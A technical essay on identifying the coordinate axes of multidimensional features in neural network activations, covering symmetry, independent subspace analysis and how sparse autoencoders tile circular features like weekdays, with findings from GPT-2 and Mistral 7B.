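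If P has no symmetry except the identity, two researchers who both choose P as the distribution of z will get the same coordinates. But they could equally have chosen the distribution of Nz, for any invertible N other than the identity, and would then have agreed on different coordinates. The asymmetry of P therefore makes the coordinates reproducible once P is chosen, but it doesn't give the axes a meaning.

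### Circles and heptagons

If the contributions are uniform on a circle, C is a multiple of the identity and every rotation and reflection preserves the distribution, so the axes can have any orientation.

If the seven weekdays are equally frequent, they also have equal variance in every direction, so the singular value decomposition in the previous section could return any orthonormal basis. But a symmetry must now map each day to a day, and only 14 orthogonal maps do this: seven rotations (including the identity) and seven reflections. The other 5,026 of the 5,040 possible relabellings of the days don't correspond to any linear map.

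Few statistical methods would distinguish the heptagon from the circle. The average m-th power of the coordinate along a direction at angle φ from Monday is the same for both up to m = 6. At m = 7, it is cos(7φ)/64 for the heptagon and zero for the circle. The fourth-order statistics that Theis uses to separate blocks therefore give no information about axes inside this block.

If the frequencies are not all equal, the identity is the only rotation that preserves them, because seven is prime and any pattern preserved by another rotation must be uniform. At most one reflection can also preserve them.

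| Frequencies of the days | Symmetries |
|---|---|
| All equal | 14 |
| Monday more common, the rest equal | 2 |
| Monday to Friday equal, Saturday and Sunday equal but rarer | 2 |
| Monday most common, Tuesday second, the rest equal | 1 |

Establishing a small difference in frequency takes many texts. If Monday accounts for 15% of the mentions and Tuesday for 14%, the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 11,600 mentions.

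Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, prove a similar criterion for matching the representations of two models without knowing which points correspond. They assume that the data have a smooth positive density on a connected manifold, and that each model gives coordinates on it. The matching is then unique if and only if no distance-preserving map of the manifold, other than the identity, preserves the data distribution. A uniform density on a sphere doesn't meet this condition, but a density with three suitably placed bumps of different heights does. On a circle, two bumps are enough. They also prove that an arbitrarily small change to a symmetric density can remove all its symmetries. Seven isolated days don't satisfy these assumptions, but the same reasoning applies to the days' frequencies.

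An experimenter can also avoid symmetry by choosing the inputs. In *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, Xu and Kanan (2026) study how to match colours across representations from geometry alone. Choosing a set of nine colours that lacks symmetry cut catastrophic failures from 75% to 2%, with the same models, number of colours and matching algorithm. For the weekday plane, one could use only texts that mention Monday, Tuesday or Thursday. The gaps between pairs of these days are one, two and three steps, and no linear map except the identity permutes their vectors.

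### Ellipses and the inner product

If we stretch the uniform circle so that the contributions trace an ellipse in R^n with semi-axes 2 and 1, their variances along the two axes are 2 and 1/2. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, therefore recovers both axes, up to order and sign.

But halving the coordinate along the long axis turns the ellipse back into the circle, so the ellipse has as many linear symmetries as the circle. For example, the map that sends (p, q) to (−2q, p/2) takes the long axis to the short one and leaves the distribution unchanged. Only four of these symmetries preserve lengths in R^n, and the principal axes are identifiable only if those lengths are meaningful.

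Lengths and angles in activation space need not affect what a network computes. If a layer computes Wx from an activation x, replacing x by Nx and W by WN^(-1), for any invertible N, gives the same result but can change the lengths and angles. Some networks, however, also divide each activation by its Euclidean length, which depends on the inner product.

### Independent coordinates

Suppose instead that two coordinates s_1 and s_2 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Any other pair of uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1 differs from them by a rotation or reflection. Rotating by φ gives

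y_1 = s_1 cos φ + s_2 sin φ and y_2 = −s_1 sin φ + s_2 cos φ.

To see whether y_1 and y_2 can be independent, compare their squares. With κ_i = E[s_i⁴] − 3, which is zero for a Gaussian, the covariance of y_1² and y_2² is

cos²φ sin²φ (κ_1 + κ_2).

For contributions uniform on a square, κ_1 = κ_2 = −1.2 and the covariance at 45 degrees is −0.6. The covariance is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, so the only independent coordinates are those along the sides of the square. If κ_1 + κ_2 = 0, identifying the coordinates requires other statistics. In general, by a 1994 theorem of Comon, independent coordinates are unique up to order, sign and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian.

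This result does not depend on an inner product. If a shear turns the square into a parallelogram, the axes of the independent coordinates are parallel to its sides, whatever the angle at which they meet.

| Contributions in the plane | Linear symmetries | Those that also preserve length |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform circle | All rotations and reflections | The same |
| Seven equally frequent days | 14 | 14 |
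| Circle stretched to an ellipse | As many as for the circle | 4 |
| Uniform square | 8 | 8 |
| Square stretched to a rectangle | 8 | 4 |

Many questions about a block can be answered without identifying its axes. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that a quantity is identifiable if it takes the same value under every remaining transformation. Any invertible linear map of the plane preserves the cyclic order of the days, up to reversal. Rotations and reflections preserve the angle between Monday and Tuesday, but shears can change it. All three kinds of map can change Tuesday's first coordinate.

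### Independent subspace analysis

The weekday plane has no pair of independent coordinates, as the previous section showed. Independent subspace analysis (ISA) extends ICA to such cases by requiring independence only between groups of coordinates. According to Theis, Cardoso introduced the general model on geometric grounds but gave no results on identifiability. Hyvärinen and Hoyer later treated groups of equal size and specified how the coordinates within a group depend on one another, which made estimation more efficient.

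Write Theis's model as x = As, with A invertible and the parts of s independent. One can rescale both sides so that E[xx^T] and E[ss^T] are the identity. This is whitening, and it gives

I = E[xx^T] = A E[ss^T] A^T = AA^T,

so A is orthogonal. The same calculation for a single block shows that the remaining change of basis inside it is orthogonal too.

Whitening uses the inner product defined by the data's covariance instead of the standard one on R^n. This removes the freedom to stretch and shear the coordinates inside a block, but it also turns the covariance ellipse into a circle, which has no distinct principal axes.

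*Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (Gutch and Theis, 2012) proves the previous section's uniqueness theorem for irreducible parts. An earlier paper, *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility*, sketched a proof.

The theorem leaves the basis inside each part free, so independence does not determine the axes there, although an ICA algorithm will still return a particular set. Theis ran three standard ICA algorithms 100 times on mixtures of a two-dimensional and a one-dimensional irreducible part. None of the runs recovered the original mixing matrix, but two of the algorithms found the correct subspaces.

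The distribution inside a block can still identify a direction in R^n. *Convolution Skew-t Distributions* (2026) applies the uniqueness theorem to blocks with skewed distributions, each described by a matrix Ξ and a skewness vector m. The data determine Ξ and m only up to an orthogonal matrix Q, which replaces Ξ by ΞQ and m by Q^T m. Q cancels in the product Ξm, so the data determine this vector even though they don't determine the entries of m.

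### Finding the coordinates first and grouping them afterwards

Searching directly for multidimensional independent parts is difficult. In *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz note that general ISA algorithms sometimes do worse than running plain ICA and then grouping its coordinates. Their separation theorem gives conditions that justify this two-step method.

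After whitening, ICA looks for the orthogonal matrix that minimises the sum of the entropies H(y_i) of the estimated coordinates, where H measures how spread out a continuous distribution is. The theorem requires that the coordinates u_1, …, u_b of every true block satisfy

H(w_1 u_1 + … + w_b u_b) ≥ w_1² H(u_1) + … + w_b² H(u_b)

for every unit vector w. In words, the entropy along any direction must be at least the weighted average of the entropies along the axes.

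The proof applies two inequalities to each estimated coordinate y_i, which is a combination of true coordinates with weights W_ij whose squares sum to 1:

1. Collect the terms of y_i block by block. The blocks are independent, and for independent variables the entropy inequality always holds. So H(y_i) is at least the weighted average of the entropies of the block terms, each rescaled to a unit combination.
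2. Inside each block, apply the condition of the theorem. Together the two steps show that H(y_i) is at least the sum of W_ij² H(s_j) over all true coordinates s_j.
3. Add up over i. The squares in each column of W also sum to 1, so the total entropy of the y_i is at least that of the s_j.

The true coordinates are therefore among the minimisers, and grouping them correctly solves the ISA problem. The published argument does not exclude other minimisers that mix blocks. One can close this gap by using the known fact that the inequality in step 1 is strict unless the block terms it combines are all Gaussian.

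A block is spherical if rotations don't change its distribution. Its coordinates along all directions then have the same distribution, and so the same entropy. Since the squares of the weights sum to 1, both sides of the condition are equal. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* extends this to elliptical blocks, which whitening makes spherical. Because the entropies are equal, the coordinates in every orthonormal basis of the block also have the same total entropy, so ICA can find the block but chooses the axes inside it arbitrarily.

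A two-dimensional block also qualifies if rotating it by 90 degrees preserves its distribution. The entropy along the lowest-entropy direction then equals the entropy along the perpendicular direction. With these two directions as axes, the weighted average equals this minimum, so no direction has lower entropy. For example, twelve equally frequent months, evenly spaced on a circle and blurred by a little noise, qualify because a 90-degree rotation moves each month by three places.

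The seven weekdays don't satisfy the condition. With slight Gaussian noise, the entropy along a direction is a constant plus the entropy of the discrete values that the days take there. Along Monday's direction several days coincide, so there are four distinct values and their entropy is 1.35. Along the perpendicular direction all seven values are distinct, and their entropy is 1.95. The condition requires at least 1.72 along Tuesday's direction, but by symmetry the entropy there is also 1.35. No other orthonormal basis works, because at most one of two perpendicular axes can pass through a day. The condition is only sufficient, so the two-step method may still succeed on weekdays.

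In *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, Póczos, Szabó and colleagues credit Cardoso with first observing that the method works, and say that there is no proof for general sources. They applied it to 4,800 computer-generated face images, reduced to 60 dimensions, and looked for four groups of coordinates. The groups corresponded mostly to the mouth, the eyebrows, the facial profile and the eyes. Such groups can be interpretable even if their individual coordinates are not.

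### What superposition changes

ISA requires at least as many observed dimensions as source dimensions, which rules out superposition. It also assumes that different blocks contribute independently, which fails if texts tend to mention weekdays and hours together.

Neither limitation matters for the coordinates inside a block once the block's contributions are known. The researcher can then examine the block's b coordinates in their own b-dimensional subspace, however many other blocks there are. She should use only texts in which the block is active, because its coordinates are all zero in the other texts, and these shared zeros can make independent coordinates look dependent.

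### Labels, tasks and paired inputs

Labels can remove the ambiguity entirely. Suppose both researchers know which contributions are Mondays and which are Tuesdays, and agree to give those days the coordinates (1, 0) and (0.62, 0.78). The Monday and Tuesday vectors are linearly independent, so only one linear map sends them to the chosen values. In general, b labelled, linearly independent points are enough for a block of dimension b. As before, the axes are fixed by agreement, and the labels are no evidence that those axes are special.

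Task labels can identify a subspace without identifying any axes within it. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear regression tasks with inputs x of known covariance Λ and outputs y = ⟨Uβ_t, x⟩ plus noise. The columns of U are an orthonormal basis of an r-dimensional subspace that all tasks share, and β_t gives the coordinates of task t in that basis. For each task, the average of xy is ΛUβ_t. Multiplying by Λ^(-1) gives Uβ_t, and these vectors span the whole subspace if the β_t span all r dimensions.

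Without task labels, if the β_t have mean zero, the average is zero and contains no information about the subspace. Even with task labels, UR and R^T β_t fit as well as U and β_t for any orthogonal R. Adding tasks can't determine R unless the researcher knows the coordinates β_t of some of them.

Similarly, pairs of representations of the same input in two networks can align the networks' coordinate systems, but they cannot determine either system on its own. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) considers whitened representations that differ by an orthogonal matrix Q. If the paired points span all b dimensions, they determine Q. If they span only r dimensions, Q is determined only up to an orthogonal matrix on the remaining b − r. For example, if each network represents weekdays in a plane, matching the Monday points determines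 Q up to a reflection, and matching the Tuesday points as well removes that ambiguity. Both planes can still be rotated together without breaking the match.

Pairs of different inputs can identify more if each pair changes only some of the underlying concepts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) trains on differences between activations, without labels for which concepts changed. In one example, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame", which changes three attributes but keeps the shape and the object the same.

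The method represents each difference with as few nonzero coordinates as possible. Suppose a plane contains two concepts, and a third of the pairs change only the first concept, a third only the second, and a third both, by continuously varying amounts. A difference then has 4/3 nonzero coordinates on average if both axes match the concepts, 5/3 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. Minimizing the number of nonzero coordinates therefore selects the correct axes, which need not be perpendicular.

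Joshi and colleagues prove the general result, up to order and scale, under three main assumptions:

- The activation is linear in the concepts, and the directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there are no more of them than dimensions.
- For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged between them change every other concept.
- The amounts of change have a continuous distribution.

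If two concepts always change together, the second assumption fails and the method can't separate them. The method still allows concepts to be statistically dependent, and a pair of samples may differ in all but one concept.

Choosing axes to make the differences between days sparse doesn't give unique axes for the weekday plane. The seven days form 21 pairs, whose differences point in only seven directions, with three pairs in each. A basis can align with at most two of these directions. If it aligns with two, six differences have one nonzero coordinate and the other 15 have two. All 21 choices of two directions work equally well. This is unsurprising, because moving from Tuesday to Wednesday changes one concept, which needs two dimensions.

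### Axes that the network uses

All these statistical criteria describe the distribution of the contributions, which depends on the texts as well as on the network. Suppose 40% of the mentions are of Monday and 10% are of each other day. The variance along Monday's direction is then 0.56 and the variance perpendicular to it is 0.35, so the first principal axis lies along Monday's direction. With a more balanced set of texts this axis disappears, even though the network is the same.

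Conversely, a network can use a particular direction in a plane even when the plane is perfectly symmetric, with the days equally frequent and equally spaced. Suppose a later neuron projects the contribution onto the direction midway between Saturday and Sunday, and responds only when the result exceeds 0.5. Saturday and Sunday both give 0.90, Monday and Friday give 0.22, and the other days give negative values, so the neuron detects weekends.

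Strictly, such a neuron fixes a linear function on the plane, not a direction. The function is constant along parallel lines, and defining an axis perpendicular to them again requires an inner product. Two neurons with linearly independent functions would give a full pair of coordinates. If many neurons compute different linear functions on the plane, there may be no single pair that the network uses.

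Experiments that change activations can test what a network uses, but replacing a block's whole contribution cannot identify the axes within it. Tang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B prompts with worked examples of a relation between words, and corrupted versions of the same prompts. Copying a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, from the intact run into the corrupted one restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying everything outside the subspace restored none. This is good evidence that the subspace carries information about the task, although, as they point out, such an intervention can steer a model through a subspace that its original computation did not use. The copied component, UU^T x, stays the same if U is replaced by UR for any orthogonal matrix R, so the result would be identical for every orthonormal basis of the subspace.

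Finding out whether the network uses particular axes requires intervening inside the subspace, for example by changing one coordinate while holding the others fixed, and comparing the effects across different bases.

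## Describing one circular feature with a block or with many single directions

Each latent of a sparse autoencoder has a single direction, so the autoencoder needs a group of separate atoms to represent the weekday plane. It can use a few atoms that span the plane, or many atoms around the circle, each active over a small range of angles. Researchers call the second arrangement tiling. A tiling can reproduce the same activations as a block, but whether the two are the same model depends on how many atoms may be active at once and how sparsity is measured.

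### Equally spaced atoms on a circle

Suppose N atoms are equally spaced around the unit circle in the weekday plane, and coefficients must be nonnegative, as in most sparse autoencoders. Let x be a point on the circle.

Suppose first that only one atom may be active. The nearest atom is at most an angle π/N from x. The best multiple of that atom differs from x by the sine of the angle between them, so the worst error is sin(π/N). Keeping this error below 0.1 takes at least 32 atoms.

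If two atoms may be active, three atoms are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, because x always lies between two neighbours less than 180 degrees apart. To find the sum of the two coefficients, let φ be the angle between x and the line midway between these neighbours. Both neighbours have component cos(π/N) along that line and x has component cos φ, so the coefficients sum to cos φ / cos(π/N). The sum is 1 when x lies on an atom and rises to 1/cos(π/N) midway between two atoms.

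No other combination of the N atoms that produces x has a smaller coefficient sum. The combinations whose coefficients sum to at most 1 fill the polygon with corners at the atoms, so the smallest possible sum for x is the factor by which one must enlarge this polygon to reach x. This smallest sum averages tan(π/N)/(π/N) over the circle.

| Atoms N | Worst error, one active atom | Largest l1 cost, exact reconstruction | Average l1 cost |
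|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding atoms beyond three does not reduce the number that are active, since almost every point of the circle takes two however large N is. It does reduce the average l1 norm, which exceeds 1 by roughly π²/(3N²). The norm cannot fall below 1, because the coefficients of unit atoms always sum to at least the length of x.

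A block needs only two atoms to give every point on the circle the same penalty. If its basis is orthonormal, the penalty is the length of the coefficient pair, which is 1 everywhere on the circle. The l1 penalty on single directions becomes the same when the atoms fill the whole circle. With eight single-direction atoms the two penalties differ by at most 8%, and with 24 by less than 1%.

For a single feature, the atoms allow the same contributions as the block if they do not all lie on one side of a line through the origin and any two of them may be active together. With several features, one also has to know which atoms belong to the same feature. With 100 planes, eight atoms per plane and three active features, the block description has 161,700 possible supports. An autoencoder that may activate any six of the 800 atoms has 3.6 × 10^14 possible supports, most of which use atoms from six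 different planes.

When a circular feature takes only isolated values, as with the seven weekdays, a tiling of single atoms can match the block on both error and penalty. Seven atoms placed at the days give zero error and an l1 penalty of 1, with one atom active at a time.

### How many atoms a small budget requires

Dalili and Mahdavi extend the one-atom calculation to higher dimensions in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Let k now be the number of atoms that may be active for one input, and consider a feature whose subspace V has dimension b > k. The theorem looks at contributions of a fixed length t and assumes that they include every direction in V within some angle ρ of one particular direction. If a set of unit atoms brings every such contribution within an error ε < t sin ρ, it contains at least

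C (t/ε)^((b−k)/k)

atoms, where C > 0 depends on b, k and ρ.

The proof compares areas. Projecting the atoms onto V never moves their spans further from a point of V, so we can assume that all the atoms lie in V. Any k atoms then span at most k dimensions, and the points of the sphere within ε of that span form a thin band that covers at most a constant times (ε/t)^(b−k) of the sphere's area. N atoms give at most kN^k such bands. Together the bands must cover a patch of fixed area, so N^k (ε/t)^(b−k) must be at least some constant. Taking k-th roots gives the theorem.

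For a circle with one active atom, the exponent is 1, so reducing the error by a factor of ten multiplies the bound by ten. For b = 8, the same reduction multiplies it by ten million when k = 1, by 1,000 when k = 2 and by ten when k = 4. Once k reaches b, an orthonormal basis of b atoms reconstructs everything exactly. The theorem allows negative coefficients, which let each atom cover two opposite arcs, so on the circle an error of 0.1 takes 16 atoms instead of 32.

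The assumption about directions excludes the seven weekdays, which need only seven atoms at any precision. It also excludes a curve that winds through three or more dimensions, because a curve cannot fill a patch of the sphere. With one active atom, the number of atoms needed for such a curve grows only as 1/ε, whatever the dimension of its subspace.

Dalili and Mahdavi also cover sums of several features with noise, but there k limits the number of atoms used for the whole activation and must still be smaller than b. For a plane, that leaves one atom to represent the whole activation, while the ordinary autoencoders in their GPT-2 comparison activate about 120. The extension also adds the noise and an interference term μmt to the error, where m is the number of active features and μ bounds the cosine between their subspaces. With μ = 0.05 and m = 10, the interference alone is half of t,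 and the bound becomes weak.

A tight overall budget can still cause tiling in practice. Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents and set the others to zero, on synthetic activations with known subspaces. They counted how many atoms made up 90% of the autoencoder's contribution to each feature's subspace. When they cut the budget from 64 active latents to 32, the count for 16-dimensional features rose from 31.8 to 646.8, and reconstruction got worse. The count for four-dimensional features stayed near 8. With the larger budget, both counts were close to twice the feature's dimension, which is the number of atoms in an orthonormal basis together with its negatives.

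### Why an l1 penalty favours extra atoms

The second theorem of Dalili and Mahdavi concerns what an autoencoder gains from extra atoms that it does not need for reconstruction. For a dictionary D and an input x, take the smallest value of

½ ‖x − Da‖² + λ ‖a‖_1

over all codes a, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The risk of D is the average of this value over inputs, here drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius t in V. Start with an orthonormal basis of V. The theorem states that adding any other unit vector of V, except the negative of a basis vector, strictly lowers the risk, provided b ≥ 2 and λ < t/√b.

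The deciding step is that the penalty leaves an error even when the basis could reconstruct x perfectly. With an orthonormal basis the loss separates into one term per coordinate, and the best code moves each coordinate of x towards zero by λ. If every coordinate is larger than λ in absolute value, the remaining error has the entry λ or −λ in every coordinate, with the same signs as x. Now add a unit atom d with coordinates c. If x has the same signs as c, the inner product of d with the remaining error is λ‖c‖_1. Giving d a coefficient a > 0 and leaving the rest of the code alone changes the loss by

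½ a² − λ (‖c‖_1 − 1) a.

Since c has length 1 and at least two nonzero entries, ‖c‖_1 is greater than 1, so a small positive a lowers the loss. The best choice of a lowers it by λ²(‖c‖_1 − 1)²/2. For all other inputs, setting a = 0 leaves the loss unchanged. Inputs with the right signs and large enough coordinates have positive probability, so the average loss falls.

On the unit circle with λ = 0.1, let the new atom lie midway between u and v, and let x point along the new atom. The basis code has two coefficients of 0.607 and a loss of 0.131. The new atom alone, with coefficient 0.9, gives a loss of 0.095. The proof guarantees a loss reduction of only 0.0009 for this input because it does not re-optimise the other two coefficients.

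Surplus atoms therefore do not end up as copies of the basis atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a basis padded with duplicates is not a local minimum, because an arbitrarily small rotation of one duplicate lowers the risk.

The result depends on finding the best code for each input and on the l1 penalty. A trained encoder computes its code in a single step and may miss the code that makes the extra atom worthwhile. TopK training has no l1 penalty, and if two atoms of a plane may be active, the error is already zero and further atoms cannot reduce it. So Dalili and Mahdavi do not claim that TopK training must fragment a feature. But in one of their synthetic tests, on a slightly noisy circle, TopK autoencoders with four active latents tiled the circle, which neither theorem explains.

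Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, prove a theorem that seems to support the opposite conclusion. The theorem assumes that b atoms of the dictionary span the feature's subspace, that any two atoms in the whole dictionary have an absolute inner product below 1/(2b − 1), and that the autoencoder reconstructs the feature with small error. Under these assumptions, an idealised sparse decoder reconstructs the whole feature from those b atoms, with an error of the same order as the autoencoder's.

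But the second condition rules out tiling. By the packing limit for single atoms, any b + 1 unit vectors in b dimensions include two with an absolute inner product of at least 1/b, which is above the allowed value whenever b ≥ 2. In a plane, the allowed value is 1/3, but any three atoms include two with an absolute inner product of at least 1/2. The theorem therefore applies only to dictionaries with no surplus atoms in the subspace, although by the l1 theorem, adding some would lower the risk.

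### Tiling common features or learning rare ones

An autoencoder has a limited number of latents, so using more of them for the weekday circle leaves fewer for other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this trade-off. They assume that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves one feature. The average loss is then the sum of p_i L(N_i) over all features, where p_i is the frequency of feature i, N_i is the number of latents assigned to it, and L is the loss on that feature. Training then amounts to dividing T latents among the features to minimize this sum.

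If every feature is a single direction of fixed strength, one latent per feature is enough, and the best division gives one latent to each of the T most common features. With manifolds, extra latents can keep reducing the loss. Michaud and colleagues let the frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)) and the loss as N_i^(−β). At the optimum, one more latent must bring the same saving wherever it goes, which gives

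N_i proportional to i^(−γ), with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

If α < β, then γ < 1 and the number of features found grows in proportion to T. In the pathological regime, where β < α, the terms i^(−γ) have a finite sum, so the most common features take up a fixed share of all latents, and the number of features found grows only as T^((1+β)/(1+α)). For α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, using ten times as many latents increases the number of features found by a factor of only 5.4, and in a very large autoencoder the most common feature alone takes up about 30% of the latents.

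A single manifold can take up most of an autoencoder's latents. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold with a small β and all the others single directions. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found 3 million features. Equating the marginal savings for β = 0.1 gives nearly the same result, with 97 million latents on the manifold and 3.3 million features found.

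Whether real features have such a small β depends on their geometry. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders with ReLU encoders, which replace negative values with zero, on single synthetic features. On a circle of fixed radius, the loss levelled off after they added dozens of latents. On some higher-dimensional spheres, it was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a measured β of about 0.05 in six to eight dimensions.

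These measurements probably understate β. With λ = 0.1, the measured loss on a feature of length 1 cannot fall below 0.0975, even with unlimited atoms. This constant flattens the measured slope but doesn't affect where the next latent is most useful. On a circle, the rest of the loss shrinks as 1/N², so β is about 2, well inside the benign regime for α = 0.5. On a sphere in b dimensions, the spacing between atoms shrinks as N^(−1/(b−1)) and the excess loss shrinks as the square of that spacing, which suggests β is about 2/(b − 1). By this estimate, only spheres in six or more dimensions would cause the pathology at α = 0.5.

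When the length of the contributions varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about 2b latents, and the autoencoders learned a basis and its negatives instead of a tiling. The l1 theorem does not predict this. Its key step deals with one contribution at a time, so extra atoms should still help when lengths vary, if the codes are optimal.

The encoder is a likely explanation. In the lowest-penalty code with N atoms on a circle, an atom is active only for points within an angle 2π/N of it, which is 45 degrees for N = 8. A ReLU latent can match that range at radius 1 by firing only when the inner product with its direction exceeds 0.707. But at radius 2 the same latent fires up to 69 degrees away, and at radius 0.5 it never fires. For N = 4 the range is 90 degrees on either side, a half-plane, which a threshold of zero detects at every radius. The four atoms are then u, v and their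 negatives, which is 2b atoms for b = 2.

If the features of language models vary in strength, as Olah's note suggests, manifolds may do little harm to scaling. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument that the pathological regime does not occur in practice, but they leave the question open.

Michaud and colleagues' estimates of α do not settle the question. In two Gemma Scope autoencoders, from a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, the frequencies of the latents fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They read this as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative, outside the range the model covers. Tiling would also distort such a measurement by splitting one common feature into several rarer latents. A more speculative estimate of α, based on how quickly language models improve with size, is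 between 0.07 and 0.34.

The directions of the latents give more direct evidence. If N atoms tile a circle evenly, neighbouring atoms have an inner product of cos(2π/N), which exceeds 0.97 from N = 26 onwards. In some Gemma Scope autoencoders, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour above that threshold. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one autoencoder and found that each one's neighbour never fired in more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not sharing a circle. This is evidence against very fine tilings but not coarse ones, because the inner product between neighbours is only 0.62 for seven atoms and 0.71 for eight. In autoencoders trained on Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours, but these may be duplicates.

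### The tiling atoms as one redundant block

If a researcher knows which N latents tile the weekday plane, she can put them all into one redundant block. The block's subspace is still the plane, so the earlier conditions for unique contributions apply for any N. When those conditions hold, the sum of the tiling atoms' contributions is unique.

As in the earlier example with seven atoms, the individual coefficients are not unique. The coefficients of N atoms in a plane can change in N − 2 independent ways without changing the sum. With eight atoms, for example, a point on one atom can be written as that atom alone or as 0.707 times the sum of its two neighbours. An analysis that ignores the grouping also loses the guarantee that the sum is unique. As with the pentagon, the ordinary spark is at most 3, so it can guarantee uniqueness only when a single atom in the whole dictionary is active.

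A sparsity rule can restore unique coefficients once the atoms are fixed. Minimizing the l1 norm selects one point on one side of the polygon, and that point is a mixture of the side's two corners in only one way. But the atoms themselves may still be arbitrary. If the contributions are uniform on the circle, rotating all N atoms by the same angle leaves the average error and the average l1 norm unchanged, so two training runs could end with any two orientations. With seven isolated weekdays, the orientation is not arbitrary, because seven atoms can represent every day with an l1 norm of 1 only if each atom points at a day.

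This freedom would make learned features differ between runs. Bhalla and colleagues compared several autoencoders trained on the same language model. The decoder directions matched only weakly across autoencoders, but the codes for inputs from a single manifold matched strongly.

### When the descriptions differ in consequence

Interpolating halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday on the circle takes a coefficient of 0.555 on each of the two neighbouring atoms. Averaging the codes for the two days gives coefficients of 0.5 and a vector of length 0.90, which lies on the chord instead of the arc. Bhalla and colleagues point out that dictionary methods whose coefficients must sum to 1 can only mix landmarks along such chords. These methods also need a separate landmark for each combination of features, so seven days and 24 hours require 7 × 24 = 168 landmarks, whereas 7 + 24 = 31 atoms are enough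 when contributions add.

Changing a single latent has a similar effect. Adding the Wednesday atom at full strength to a Tuesday contribution gives a vector of length 1.80 that points midway between the two days. In the block description, moving from Tuesday to Wednesday is a rotation by 51.4 degrees, which lowers one atom's coefficient and raises the other's. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering a model through single latents is often ineffective or brittle.

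The two descriptions also give different feature counts. The block counts as one active feature, while a tiling of a continuous circle usually has two active latents out of N. Each latent is active on 2/N of the circle, so if the feature occurs in 1% of texts, each of 24 tiling latents occurs in about 0.08%. A researcher who treats latents as features would report 24 rare features instead of a single common one.

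She could also misread an intermediate vector. A vector midway between Tuesday and Wednesday might be a single value, such as midnight on Tuesday, or two separate features that are both present. Its length can help her decide, because a value on the circle has length 1, while two separate features at full strength would add up to a vector of length 1.80.

Seven latents that each respond to one day of the week look unrelated when examined individually, and their cyclic order appears only in the inner products between their directions. A block represents all seven days in one plane, but that plane also contains the centre of the circle and every point between the days. Whether the feature has seven values or a continuum depends on which contributions in the plane occur. Finding out requires texts about times between one day and the next.

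## Circular features found in trained language models

Engels and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on texts of this kind at the end of their study. They had begun by searching language models for multidimensional features without specifying which ones to look for.

### Measuring irreducibility

The definition of a reducible feature requires it to split exactly into parts that are independent or never active together. Real activations rarely split this way, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes, two dimensions at a time.

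The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations of the plane. Mutual information is zero when the coordinates are independent and grows with how strongly they depend on each other. The index is estimated by rescaling the points, trying 1,000 angles, and computing the mutual information at each angle from the counts of points in a 40 × 40 grid. A low value means the feature nearly splits into independent parts.

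The mixture index is the largest fraction of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. For a direction v and an offset c, the band contains the points f with

|⟨v, f⟩ + c| < ε × the root mean square of ⟨v, f⟩ + c,

where ε is 0.1. They search for the best v and c by gradient descent on a smoothed version of this fraction. A high value suggests a mixture of lower-dimensional features. For example, two perpendicular directions that take turns equally often give at least 50%.

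For seven equally frequent days on a perfect circle, the best band contains two days, so the mixture index is 29%, compared with 22% for a uniform circle. The separability index of the seven days is 1.95 bits, far from zero. Both indices therefore support treating the weekdays as one feature. Under the exact definition, however, the weekdays count as a mixture, because any distribution does if some line contains part but not all of its probability, and the line through Wednesday and Saturday contains two sevenths. Only the softened indices are therefore useful for features with isolated values.

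### The search in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues looked for candidate subspaces by clustering the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders. For layer 7 of GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 latents into 1,000 groups by spectral clustering. For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, with 65,536 latents, they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and took the connected components, which gave about 2,700 groups. They then reconstructed the activations using only the latents in each group, skipped inputs on which none of those latents was active, and plotted the principal components.

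The researchers inspected about 500 groups in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral. In both models they found the days of the week and the months in circular order, and in GPT-2 they also found the years of the twentieth century. They had not used the two indices to guide this inspection, but the indices matched its results fairly well. When they ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 groups by the indices, averaged over several planes per group, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

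The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the feature is present, and the circle's radius grows with it, so the shape is closer to a cone. A block for these weekday contributions would need three dimensions, one more than the idealised weekday plane.

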